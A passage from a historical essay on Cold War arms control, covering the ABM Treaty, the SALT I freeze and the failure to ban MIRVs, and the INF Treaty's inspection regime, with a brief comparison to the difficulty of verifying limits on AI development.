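American opinion was changing too. In September 1967 McNamara had announced a limited system called Sentinel, designed to defend against a future Chinese missile force. It was a compromise with the military, who saw it as a first step towards a defence against the Soviet Union. Residents of several large cities then learned that the government planned to put interceptors with nuclear warheads near their homes, and many objected fiercely.

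In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites that would begin by protecting missile silos. Supporters of mutual vulnerability disliked defending silos less than defending cities, because it protected a country's ability to retaliate. Many senators still opposed the system for its cost, its technical weaknesses and its likely effect on the arms race, and the Vietnam War had made them more hostile to military programmes. In August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

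The vote changed the minds of some of Safeguard's strongest supporters. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than any the Soviet Union could build. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that by the autumn they had lost hope that Congress would approve 12 sites soon. They began to favour a strict ABM limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to roughly the number of sites that American senators would fund.

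### An offer that Moscow accepted

In April 1970 the American delegation proposed, among other options, that each side should defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger probably expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead the Soviets showed interest at once. Laird worried that the news would leak, because senators would be even less willing to fund a large system if the Soviets were content with a small one. Congress also had little interest in a site at Washington. The United States had therefore offered a deal that would let the Soviet Union keep the system it was building but might leave the United States with none.

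The United States tried to withdraw its own proposal. In 1971 the Pentagon, encouraged by signs that Congress might fund more sites after all, asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The American delegation later reduced this to two to one, but the Soviet side insisted on equality.

The talks were also stuck on whether to limit offensive weapons, and the two governments had swapped positions on this since Glassboro. According to a history of the treaty by NTI, an American research organisation, Moscow now wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. The Soviet missile force was growing quickly, and Nixon hoped to halt that growth by offering American restraint on defences in return.

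Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock through private talks outside the formal negotiations, which officials called the back channel. These talks had already caused trouble early in 1970, when Kissinger secretly told Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement while the American delegation under Gerard Smith was trying to negotiate a comprehensive one. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would sign an ABM treaty together with "certain measures" on offensive arms. Cameron thinks that Nixon hurried the talks because he needed a success. The war in Vietnam was going badly, and his approach to China had produced nothing until that spring.

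The back channel let two leaders strike a bargain that their delegations had no authority to make, but the delegations still had to write the treaty word by word, including difficult rules for lasers and other defences that nobody had yet built. Burr gives them much of the credit for the result. Kissinger distrusted his own negotiators and worried that they might take the credit away from Nixon.

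The Pentagon tried once more for a better deal, one that would have let the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept one site at Moscow. By then Nixon and Kissinger had concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers, and they settled on two sites each.

### What the treaty limited and how each side checked

| Subject | Rule |
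|---|---|
| National defence | Neither side may defend its whole territory, or any region beyond the permitted sites |
| Sites | Two each, one at the capital and one at a missile field, at least 1,300 km apart; one each after 1974 |
| Interceptors | No more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each site |
| Mobile systems | No development, testing or deployment at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land |
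| New early-warning radars | Only on the edge of the country, facing outwards |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests |

A hundred interceptors could do little against more than a thousand warheads. The distance between the sites prevented either side from joining them into a regional defence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American system began operating in October 1975 and closed four months later because it offered so little protection.

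The radar rule dealt with the risk of breakout. Interceptors are useless without large radars to track incoming warheads, and these radars take years to build. A country that secretly wanted a national defence might therefore build the radars first, then quickly add the interceptors. A radar on the coast facing out to sea can warn of an attack, but it is badly placed to guide a battle over the interior and easier for an enemy to destroy.

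Each side checked the other's compliance by "national technical means", which meant its own satellites and other monitoring systems. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with these systems or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Until then, non-interference had been only an informal understanding. Satellites were enough because launchers and large radars stay in one place and are big enough to see from above, so neither country had to admit inspectors.

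The treaty allowed tests of fixed, land-based ABM systems at agreed ranges and did not restrict laboratory research. A complete ban on ABM systems would have been easier to check, since any test would have been a violation. The negotiators instead had to define how powerful a radar could be and what kind of test would make an anti-aircraft missile count as an ABM. Maurer finds that Laird and Packard accepted the greater risk of Soviet cheating because they wanted American testing to continue.

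The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Each government had a commissioner and a small delegation, who met regularly to discuss suspicious activities, agree on how to dismantle banned equipment, and consider amendments. The commission could not punish either side, but each could ask for an explanation before deciding that the other was cheating. It continued to meet after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997), it finished its 55th session in August 1997, with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan attending as successor states.

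### Stability, cost or advantage

Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each following from a belief about what causes war. People who blame war on arms makers and armed services want disarmament. Those who blame particular weapons want stability, and try to limit whatever rewards striking first. Those who blame aggressive countries want advantage, which means limits that hold back the enemy more than their own country.

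Stability best explains why the treaty banned national defences and allowed a few local ones. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, argued for the treaty on those grounds. But stability does not explain why the Pentagon supported it, since Laird and Packard still thought defences were a good idea. They wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building them while Congress would not let the United States compete.

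Maurer's evidence for this is strong because much of it comes from what officials asked for in private. Besides demanding unequal numbers of sites, they insisted on the withdrawal clause, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation thought unnecessary. Kissinger wanted both stability and advantage, and told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." The evidence is weaker on what the United States obtained, because Nixon refused to press the most one-sided demands and the final limits were equal.

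Cost mattered to both governments. Johnson wanted to avoid paying for an ABM race during the Vietnam War, and Kosygin complained to him at Glassboro about the competing demands on the Soviet budget. But either government could have saved money by stopping on its own. Johnson wanted a treaty because he feared conservatives would punish him if he stopped building while the Soviet Union continued. In this case the rivalry was part of the reason for an agreement, because only an agreement could bind both sides.

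The treaty counts against the strong version of the race explanation. Two governments that planned for nuclear war against each other accepted a limit on weapons that might have protected them, and some of the Americans most hostile to Moscow supported the limit because of that hostility. A defender of the strong version could reply that the United States gave up little, since Congress had already refused to pay for a large system. That is a fair point about 1972, but the treaty had no end date and also restricted what later presidents could test and build.

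As with the test ban, verification made the treaty possible but does not explain its date, since American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites when Kosygin turned Johnson down. By 1970 the Soviet Union had come much closer to the United States in missiles, and it wanted to stop the American missile defence programme. The Senate's opposition to Safeguard had limited what American leaders could hope to build. The pretext version can explain the American shift, which began in domestic politics, but it explains the Soviet shift less well, because the main changes there were in the military balance and in what Soviet leaders had learned about missile defence.

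### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the American withdrawal

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, which broke the rule on early-warning radars. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration did not believe this and raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, without success.

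The radar was probably meant to warn of missiles from American submarines in the North Pacific. A legal site on the far north-eastern coast would have cost much more to build and supply. If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save money rather than to prepare a national defence, but American officials could not confirm that from photographs. In 1987 Moscow let a group from the US Congress visit the unfinished site. Two years later it agreed to demolish the radar, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

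The monitoring worked well. The United States found the radar years before it could have operated, which left ample time to respond if the Soviets had gone on to build a national defence. Correcting the violation took six years and a new Soviet leadership. Meanwhile, the United States was also straining the treaty, because Reagan's lawyers had reinterpreted it to allow tests of his missile defence programme.

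By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought that missile defence was ready for serious testing, and they worried more about North Korea and Iraq than about Russia. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. People who had wanted stability saw the withdrawal as a betrayal. Maurer points out that the treaty's more competitive supporters had intended this outcome, since they had always regarded the treaty as a way to restrain Moscow until the United States was ready to build missile defences.

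The treaty lasted through the final 19 years of the Cold War and ended when the two countries were on fairly good terms. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could get through any new defence. The day after the treaty expired, Russia abandoned START II, which would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

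## The SALT I Interim Agreement and the failure to limit multiple warheads

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on the same day as the ABM Treaty. It froze the number of launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) that each country could have for long-range missiles for five years. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. By 1990 the two countries had slightly fewer long-range missiles than in 1972, but several thousand more warheads.

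### Five years without new silos

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The figures in this paragraph come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A country that wanted more submarine tubes than it had in 1972 had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers. The United States could give up its 54 old Titan missiles, but because each of its submarines carried 16 missiles, this would in practice have allowed three more submarines with 48 missiles in total. The Soviet Union started with 2,358 launchers, counting both silos and submarine tubes, and the United States started with 1,710.

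Both countries could put newer missiles in their existing silos if they kept the silos within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* endorses a description of the limits as "temporary, high, and incompletely agreed."

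The negotiators did not agree on whether to ban missiles on mobile launchers. The United States wanted a ban because these missiles would be hard to monitor. When the Soviet side refused, the American delegation announced that it would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

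The United States gave up little by accepting the freeze because it was not building more launchers. It had stopped adding land-based missiles in the late 1960s. American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), explain that even a crash programme could not have produced a new missile submarine before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the freeze would limit it to 62.

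The case for the silo limit was weaker. According to the same notes, Moscow might not have planned to build more silos, so the limit may simply have recorded a Soviet decision to stop. Only the submarine limit is therefore a good counterexample to the strong version of the race explanation.

Nixon shared some of his critics' doubts about the numbers, but Cameron judges that he could not have got a better deal while Congress opposed new weapons and the Soviet Union kept building them. The launcher count also left out an American lead in warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes a June 1972 letter from Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, which said that the 1,710 American missiles came to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. Kissinger told senators that month that the agreement confined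 the competition to technology, where the United States was ahead.

Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, expected only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans to accept that the Soviet Union deserved more launchers because it had an active building programme. He thought the rest would ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

### What a satellite could count

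The agreement relied on the same monitoring clauses as the ABM Treaty. Satellites could spot a new silo because building one leaves a large hole in the ground for months. A missile submarine is harder to follow at sea, but a country builds it slowly in one of a few known shipyards, where satellites can photograph each new hull.

An earlier proposal had failed partly because satellites could not check it. In 1964 the United States suggested freezing both countries' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Checking this would have required inspectors at missile factories, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials were also reluctant to have Soviet inspectors in their own factories, and worried that visits might reveal the design of American warheads. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the later agreement possible. Even then, satellites could reliably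 count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The two cases fit the conditional version of the race explanation, which predicts an agreement once each side can verify the other's compliance. They don't isolate the effect of verification, though, because the military balance also changed. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

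### How one missile threatens several silos

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a bus, a small vehicle with its own engine. After the main rocket burns out, the bus adjusts its speed and direction, releases one warhead, then adjusts again before releasing the next, so the warheads can hit targets hundreds of kilometres apart.

Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in 1965. Its supporters argued that MIRVs would let the United States send more warheads at Moscow than Soviet interceptors could stop. MIRVs were also a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads without building new silos.

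MIRVs were dangerous because they favoured whoever fired first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, a country that fires all 1,000 destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none of its own left. With three warheads per missile, it can hit all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333. The victim's submarines could still retaliate, but in a crisis both countries would have a reason to launch their land-based missiles before they lost them.

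In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director, Gerard Smith, also led the SALT delegation, predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its very large SS-9 missiles. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo.

### The last stage that outsiders could see

From above, a silo looks the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. To count them, an inspector would have to look under the missile's nose cone, and Moscow rejected inspections as too intrusive. Flight tests were easier to observe, because radars and satellites could detect several warheads separating from one rocket. American intelligence analysts concluded in July 1968 that they could detect MIRV tests but could not tell a deployed missile with MIRVs from an ordinary one.

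Negotiators therefore had to ban MIRVs before either country had tested them enough to rely on them. The United States held its first test on 16 August 1968, days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT until November 1969. By June 1969 it had flown seven MIRV tests on land-based missiles, and it planned 21 more over the following year. Raymond Garthoff, the chief of staff of the SALT delegation, attributed much of the failure to ban MIRVs to the delay. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said it had been "barely possible" to stop MIRVs when SALT began, but that by early 1970 the United States had a MIRV ready to deploy.

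Some people in Washington tried to stop MIRVs while there was still time. In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator, asked Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the president's options. Smith then proposed "Stop Where We Are", a plan to freeze the number of land-based launchers and ban MIRVs, mobile missiles and ABMs. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

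The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary" and lacked the protections of a treaty. They were right about the lack of protections, as the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had shown. Their objection about trust was weaker, because the United States could have watched for Soviet tests itself. Even Laird, the defence secretary, agreed in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September. Nixon did not let Smith present the plan, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

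### The two proposals of 1970

Congress kept up the pressure, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling on both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed a MIRV ban, and the Soviet delegation responded with its own proposal for a ban.

| Subject | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
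| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a MIRV, while the United States, which had nearly finished its own tests, could have built thousands and stored them. If the treaty collapsed, only the United States would have had MIRVs ready to install. The Soviet terms would have let Moscow catch up in testing and then rely on a production ban that satellites could not verify. Each side therefore had good reason to refuse the other's proposal, which would have given its rival a chance to break out of the treaty.

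The American proposal had other conditions. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, lists inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, limits on improving them and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union might turn anti-aircraft missiles into a defence against ballistic missiles, and said it needed MIRVs as insurance. This was a real technical worry, but it made a MIRV ban depend on Soviet concessions about a different weapon.

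The obvious compromise was to ban both testing and production. Garthoff told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the American delegation asked for permission to add a production ban to its proposal, and that Washington refused. Senior Soviet officials told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing even though the United States was ahead. Kissinger later insisted that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Garthoff's evidence that the Soviets would have agreed is second-hand, and their official proposal did allow testing. But Kissinger could have found out whether they would agree by letting the delegation propose both bans.

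Kieninger concludes from the American records that Kissinger added on-site inspection so that Moscow would reject the offer. Kissinger's memoirs support this. He wrote that the offer would give Washington "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations." His scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy thought American intelligence could safely monitor bans on MIRVs and ABMs without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon that critics could fairly call the American proposal unreasonable. He also doubted that the Soviet Union would give up MIRVs later if the two sides dropped them from the main negotiations.

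Verification was therefore partly a pretext in this case. But the pretext version of the race explanation claims that governments use the rival to excuse refusals they make for other reasons. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, and they used inspection to hide that motive from Congress.

Of the cases so far, this one best supports the race explanation. A ban was technically possible for a time, but the leading country did not want to give up its lead. The strong version still fails, because the same two governments were negotiating limits on launchers and missile defences in the same months. The case shows that the conditional version must require both a way to check compliance and a leading country that thinks a limit is worth more than its lead.

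### More warheads on the same number of missiles

The American lead lasted about four years. The Soviet Union started testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, began deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American intelligence forecasts of as many as 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s were far too high, but the actual growth was still large.

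| | United States, 1972 | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,672 | 2,358 | 2,338 |
| Warheads | about 5,900 | 8,210 | about 3,700 | 9,416 |

The 1972 warhead figures come from Haig, who was trying to win support for the agreement. The 1990 figures are the missile totals from data the two governments exchanged for START, the treaty that finally reduced these weapons. Taken at face value, the figures show that Soviet warheads grew two and a half times while the number of launchers hardly changed. The freeze worked for launchers, but both countries put their effort into what it did not cover, including warheads.

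By early 1973 Kissinger was telling colleagues that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev rejected it.

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. Five years later he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Yet Krepon points to a July 1970 memo in which Kissinger had already warned Nixon that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too.

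The United States still had reasons to deploy MIRVs. Kissinger saw them as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 missiles that the Soviet Union was adding each year. Cameron adds that new weapons helped reassure America's allies in Europe and secured the Pentagon's support for SALT. If so, a MIRV ban might have prevented the agreement on launchers. That would explain why Nixon did not want a ban in 1970, but it does not show that the US lead in warheads was worth having. The lead was temporary, and the United States then faced larger Soviet missiles that could carry more warheads.

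### A limited comparison with AI

Writing in 2021 for CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, former Pentagon official Eric Edelman mentions in passing that AI is among the technologies that could greatly complicate arms control. The MIRV talks illustrate the difficulty. The United States went from its first MIRV test to a finished weapon in about two years, and the Nixon administration spent ten months of that time preparing to negotiate. AI developers release new frontier models more often than every two years. American leaders have also said they do not want to lose their lead over China. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what model its chips are training, just as photographs of a silo could not show how many warheads were inside.

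AI models can be tested less visibly than MIRVs. A MIRV had to fly thousands of kilometres before its makers could trust it, and the other side could watch, whereas a company can train and test an AI model inside a building. The MIRV case is also no guide to how long a lead in AI would last. The American lead in MIRVs lasted four years, which was long enough for Washington to refuse a ban but short enough for Kissinger to regret the refusal. A government that expected its lead to be permanent would be even less willing to bargain, and might never have reason to regret refusing.

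### The Jackson amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who had supported Nixon on defence, made the criticism that Wright had predicted. He thought the president had given away too much. Because the Interim Agreement was not a formal treaty under American law, Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve it by joint resolution. Jackson proposed an amendment requesting that the president seek a permanent treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate adopted the amendment in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35.

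The Senate used Jackson's amendment to warn the president what it would expect from the next talks, though the amendment did not change the Interim Agreement or legally bind him. Jackson had a reasonable point, since the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on its larger number of missiles and erase the American lead in warheads. But equal numbers of launchers alone would not prevent this, because neither country would have to limit the number of warheads on each missile.

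In March 1974 Kissinger tried to get the Soviet Union to accept fewer missiles with MIRVs than the United States in exchange for a higher total of launchers, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. That November, in Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. At eight warheads each, 1,320 missiles could carry more than 10,000. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal limits, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that they were so far above existing levels that the Soviet Union could have deployed another 1,200 weapons.

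## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987

The SALT agreements limited missiles that could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, but left out shorter-range ones, such as Soviet missiles that could reach London but not New York. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, banned both countries from having any ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both had recently deployed such missiles and had to eliminate them. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missile bases, as the United States had been proposing for more than 30 years.

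### The SS-20 and the zero option

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three independently targetable warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. By January 1985 it had at least 396 launchers, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). Until the end of 1983 the United States had no comparable missile in Europe. Because the superpowers had reached rough strategic parity, NATO governments worried that Soviet leaders might think Washington would not risk its own cities to defend Europe.

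Soviet leaders seem to have given this reaction little thought. Vitaly Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence industry department, recalled that the defence minister and a few party secretaries decided to deploy the missile without expert advice, under pressure from its designers and factories. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton use his account as an example of arms makers driving a decision whose political consequences nobody had considered.

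In December 1979 NATO decided that the United States would put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles (small pilotless jets) in five European countries by 1988, while negotiating with Moscow for equal limits. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, think that Reagan meant it, but that the Pentagon saw it as public relations and American hawks expected Moscow to refuse.

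Moscow did refuse, since it would have had to scrap hundreds of working missiles in return for NATO cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed. It proposed instead that each side keep 300 missiles and aircraft in and around Europe, with British and French weapons counted on the American side, which would have left no room for the new American missiles. In 1983 the United States offered to accept any equal number of warheads up to 572. The Soviet delegation rejected every number that allowed an American deployment, and it walked out of the talks on 23 November, as the first missiles arrived. Over the following year the Soviet Union started work on more than ten SS-20 bases, the most in any year.

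### Missile defence and the summit at Reykjavik

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences in space that he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He disliked relying on the threat of retaliation. On a visit to the American warning centre in Colorado in 1979, he had learned that it could do no more for a city under attack than warn people 10 to 15 minutes ahead.

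Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, objected that a missile shield like SDI could help the United States strike first. The ABM Treaty was based on the same reasoning, which Moscow had once been slow to accept. Reagan replied that SDI was defensive and offered to share it. Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Gorbachev also had a competitive motive. Soviet briefing papers noted that if the United States held off testing in space for ten years, the Soviet Union could narrow the American lead.

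In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting by halving long-range arsenals and removing Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan. It thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) cites Gorbachev's biographer, Andrei Grachev, who thought that Gorbachev, by adopting the plan, had "trapped" his generals into supporting deep cuts.

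Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, none of them in Europe. The Soviet side also accepted, in principle, data exchanges, observed destruction and on-site inspection. But Gorbachev would agree to the INF terms only as part of a package in which the United States confined SDI research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories", and the summit ended without an agreement.

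The two governments were closer to agreement than the Americans realised. On 30 October the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided that it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space. It also decided not to tell the Americans until they had explained what they meant by "laboratory". Shultz wanted the negotiators to discuss which tests the ABM Treaty permitted, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed any new limits and prevailed. The Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, therefore never revealed the concession.

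### Gorbachev unties the package

On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him to separate the INF missiles from the dispute over SDI. His main reason was American politics. Reagan was in trouble over the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Yakovlev thought that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing after an 18-month pause, and he wanted to limit the damage to its reputation in Europe.

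The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. He had reversed himself before. The Soviet Union had tied INF to missile defence in March 1985, dropped the link that November and restored it at Reykjavik.

SDI had also come to look less dangerous. Von Hippel (2026) recounts in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that Gorbachev's scientific advisers Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev argued that the Soviet Union could defeat the system for much less than it would cost to build. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, called it "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. But even a limited Soviet response might have cost $30 billion to $40 billion, so Gorbachev still had reason to want SDI stopped.

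Shultz went to Moscow in April and asked for the treaty to include missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 of these in service and the United States had none. Gorbachev offered to eliminate them. Shultz's instructions did not allow for this, so he had to argue that the United States should be allowed to build some too. "But we want to eliminate these missiles," Gorbachev told him. Gorbachev also gave up the new SS-23, although Soviet officials said its range was only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover.

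The SS-23 concession angered many Soviet officers. On 28 May a West German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to retire about 150 senior officers, including the defence minister. In July he agreed to scrap the missiles in Asia as well. The last large obstacle was West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, which had American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to dismantle the missiles.

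### What the treaty destroyed

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These figures come from the National Security Archive (2019). The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the difference in warheads was even larger because each SS-20 carried three.

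The ban covered ground-launched missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads, but not missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). A cruise missile banned on a lorry could therefore be legal on a submarine. The United States wanted to keep that freedom, so in the START talks that followed it refused to include nuclear cruise missiles at sea. It promised only to deploy no more than 880, with no inspections to confirm the number.

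The treaty did not require the two countries to destroy their nuclear explosives. Crews removed the explosives and the guidance equipment before they destroyed a missile, partly because the Americans thought destroying warheads would be very hard to verify. The treaty took away a fast way of delivering nuclear weapons to targets in Europe but did not by itself reduce the stock of nuclear explosives.

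### How the inspectors worked

The inspections started from data the two governments had exchanged. Each listed its missiles and launchers, their locations and their technical characteristics, and supplied photographs and site plans. The Soviet Union delivered its data in four instalments, the last of them six days before the signing.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. From 1 July, inspection teams of ten had 60 days to check the lists against what was on the ground. These baseline inspections covered 130 Soviet sites, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 American sites, including some in Western Europe. The treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in its first full year, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). In 1987, all the signatories to an earlier European agreement on observing military exercises had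 together carried out five inspections under it.

After the baseline visits, inspectors could return to listed sites at short notice. The Soviet negotiators wanted more warning and had assumed that inspectors would count only the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans insisted that a team reach a site within a few hours of naming it, before anybody could move a missile. They also won the right to look inside any building or container large enough to hide a missile, a missile stage or a launcher.

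Inspectors also watched the destruction. Crews blew up or burned the ballistic missiles, and cut up and crushed the cruise missiles. Each side could destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them in the first six months. The Americans had resisted this because every launch could double as a flight test and help keep a hidden force reliable. They accepted it once both sides agreed that the missiles would transmit only the data needed for safety. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

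As with missile defences, a total ban was easier to check than a limit. After the three-year destruction period, a single SS-20 anywhere would be a violation. Under the limit of 100 warheads the leaders had discussed at Reykjavik, both countries would have needed factories and test flights to maintain the missiles they kept.

### Twenty centimetres at Votkinsk

A few weeks before the signing, the Soviet Union disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. A factory at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, had assembled both and was still making the SS-25. The SS-25 left the factory in a sealed canister, so an inspector could not see whether the missile inside was an SS-25 or an SS-20.

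The Soviet negotiators proposed a permanent American post at the factory, an idea the Americans had first suggested. Up to 30 inspectors could live there for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the fence and stop any railway wagon big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory.

The inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. The treaty gave them two ways to measure it:

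- an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which could image each missile inside its canister
- a right to open eight canisters a year, which the inspectors chose at random

The eight openings would have been a weak check without the X-rays. Suppose that 50 missiles left the factory in a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Eight random openings would miss all five about 40 per cent of the time. At the bases, the Americans relied on national technical means. Up to six times a year, they could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles outside for satellites to photograph.

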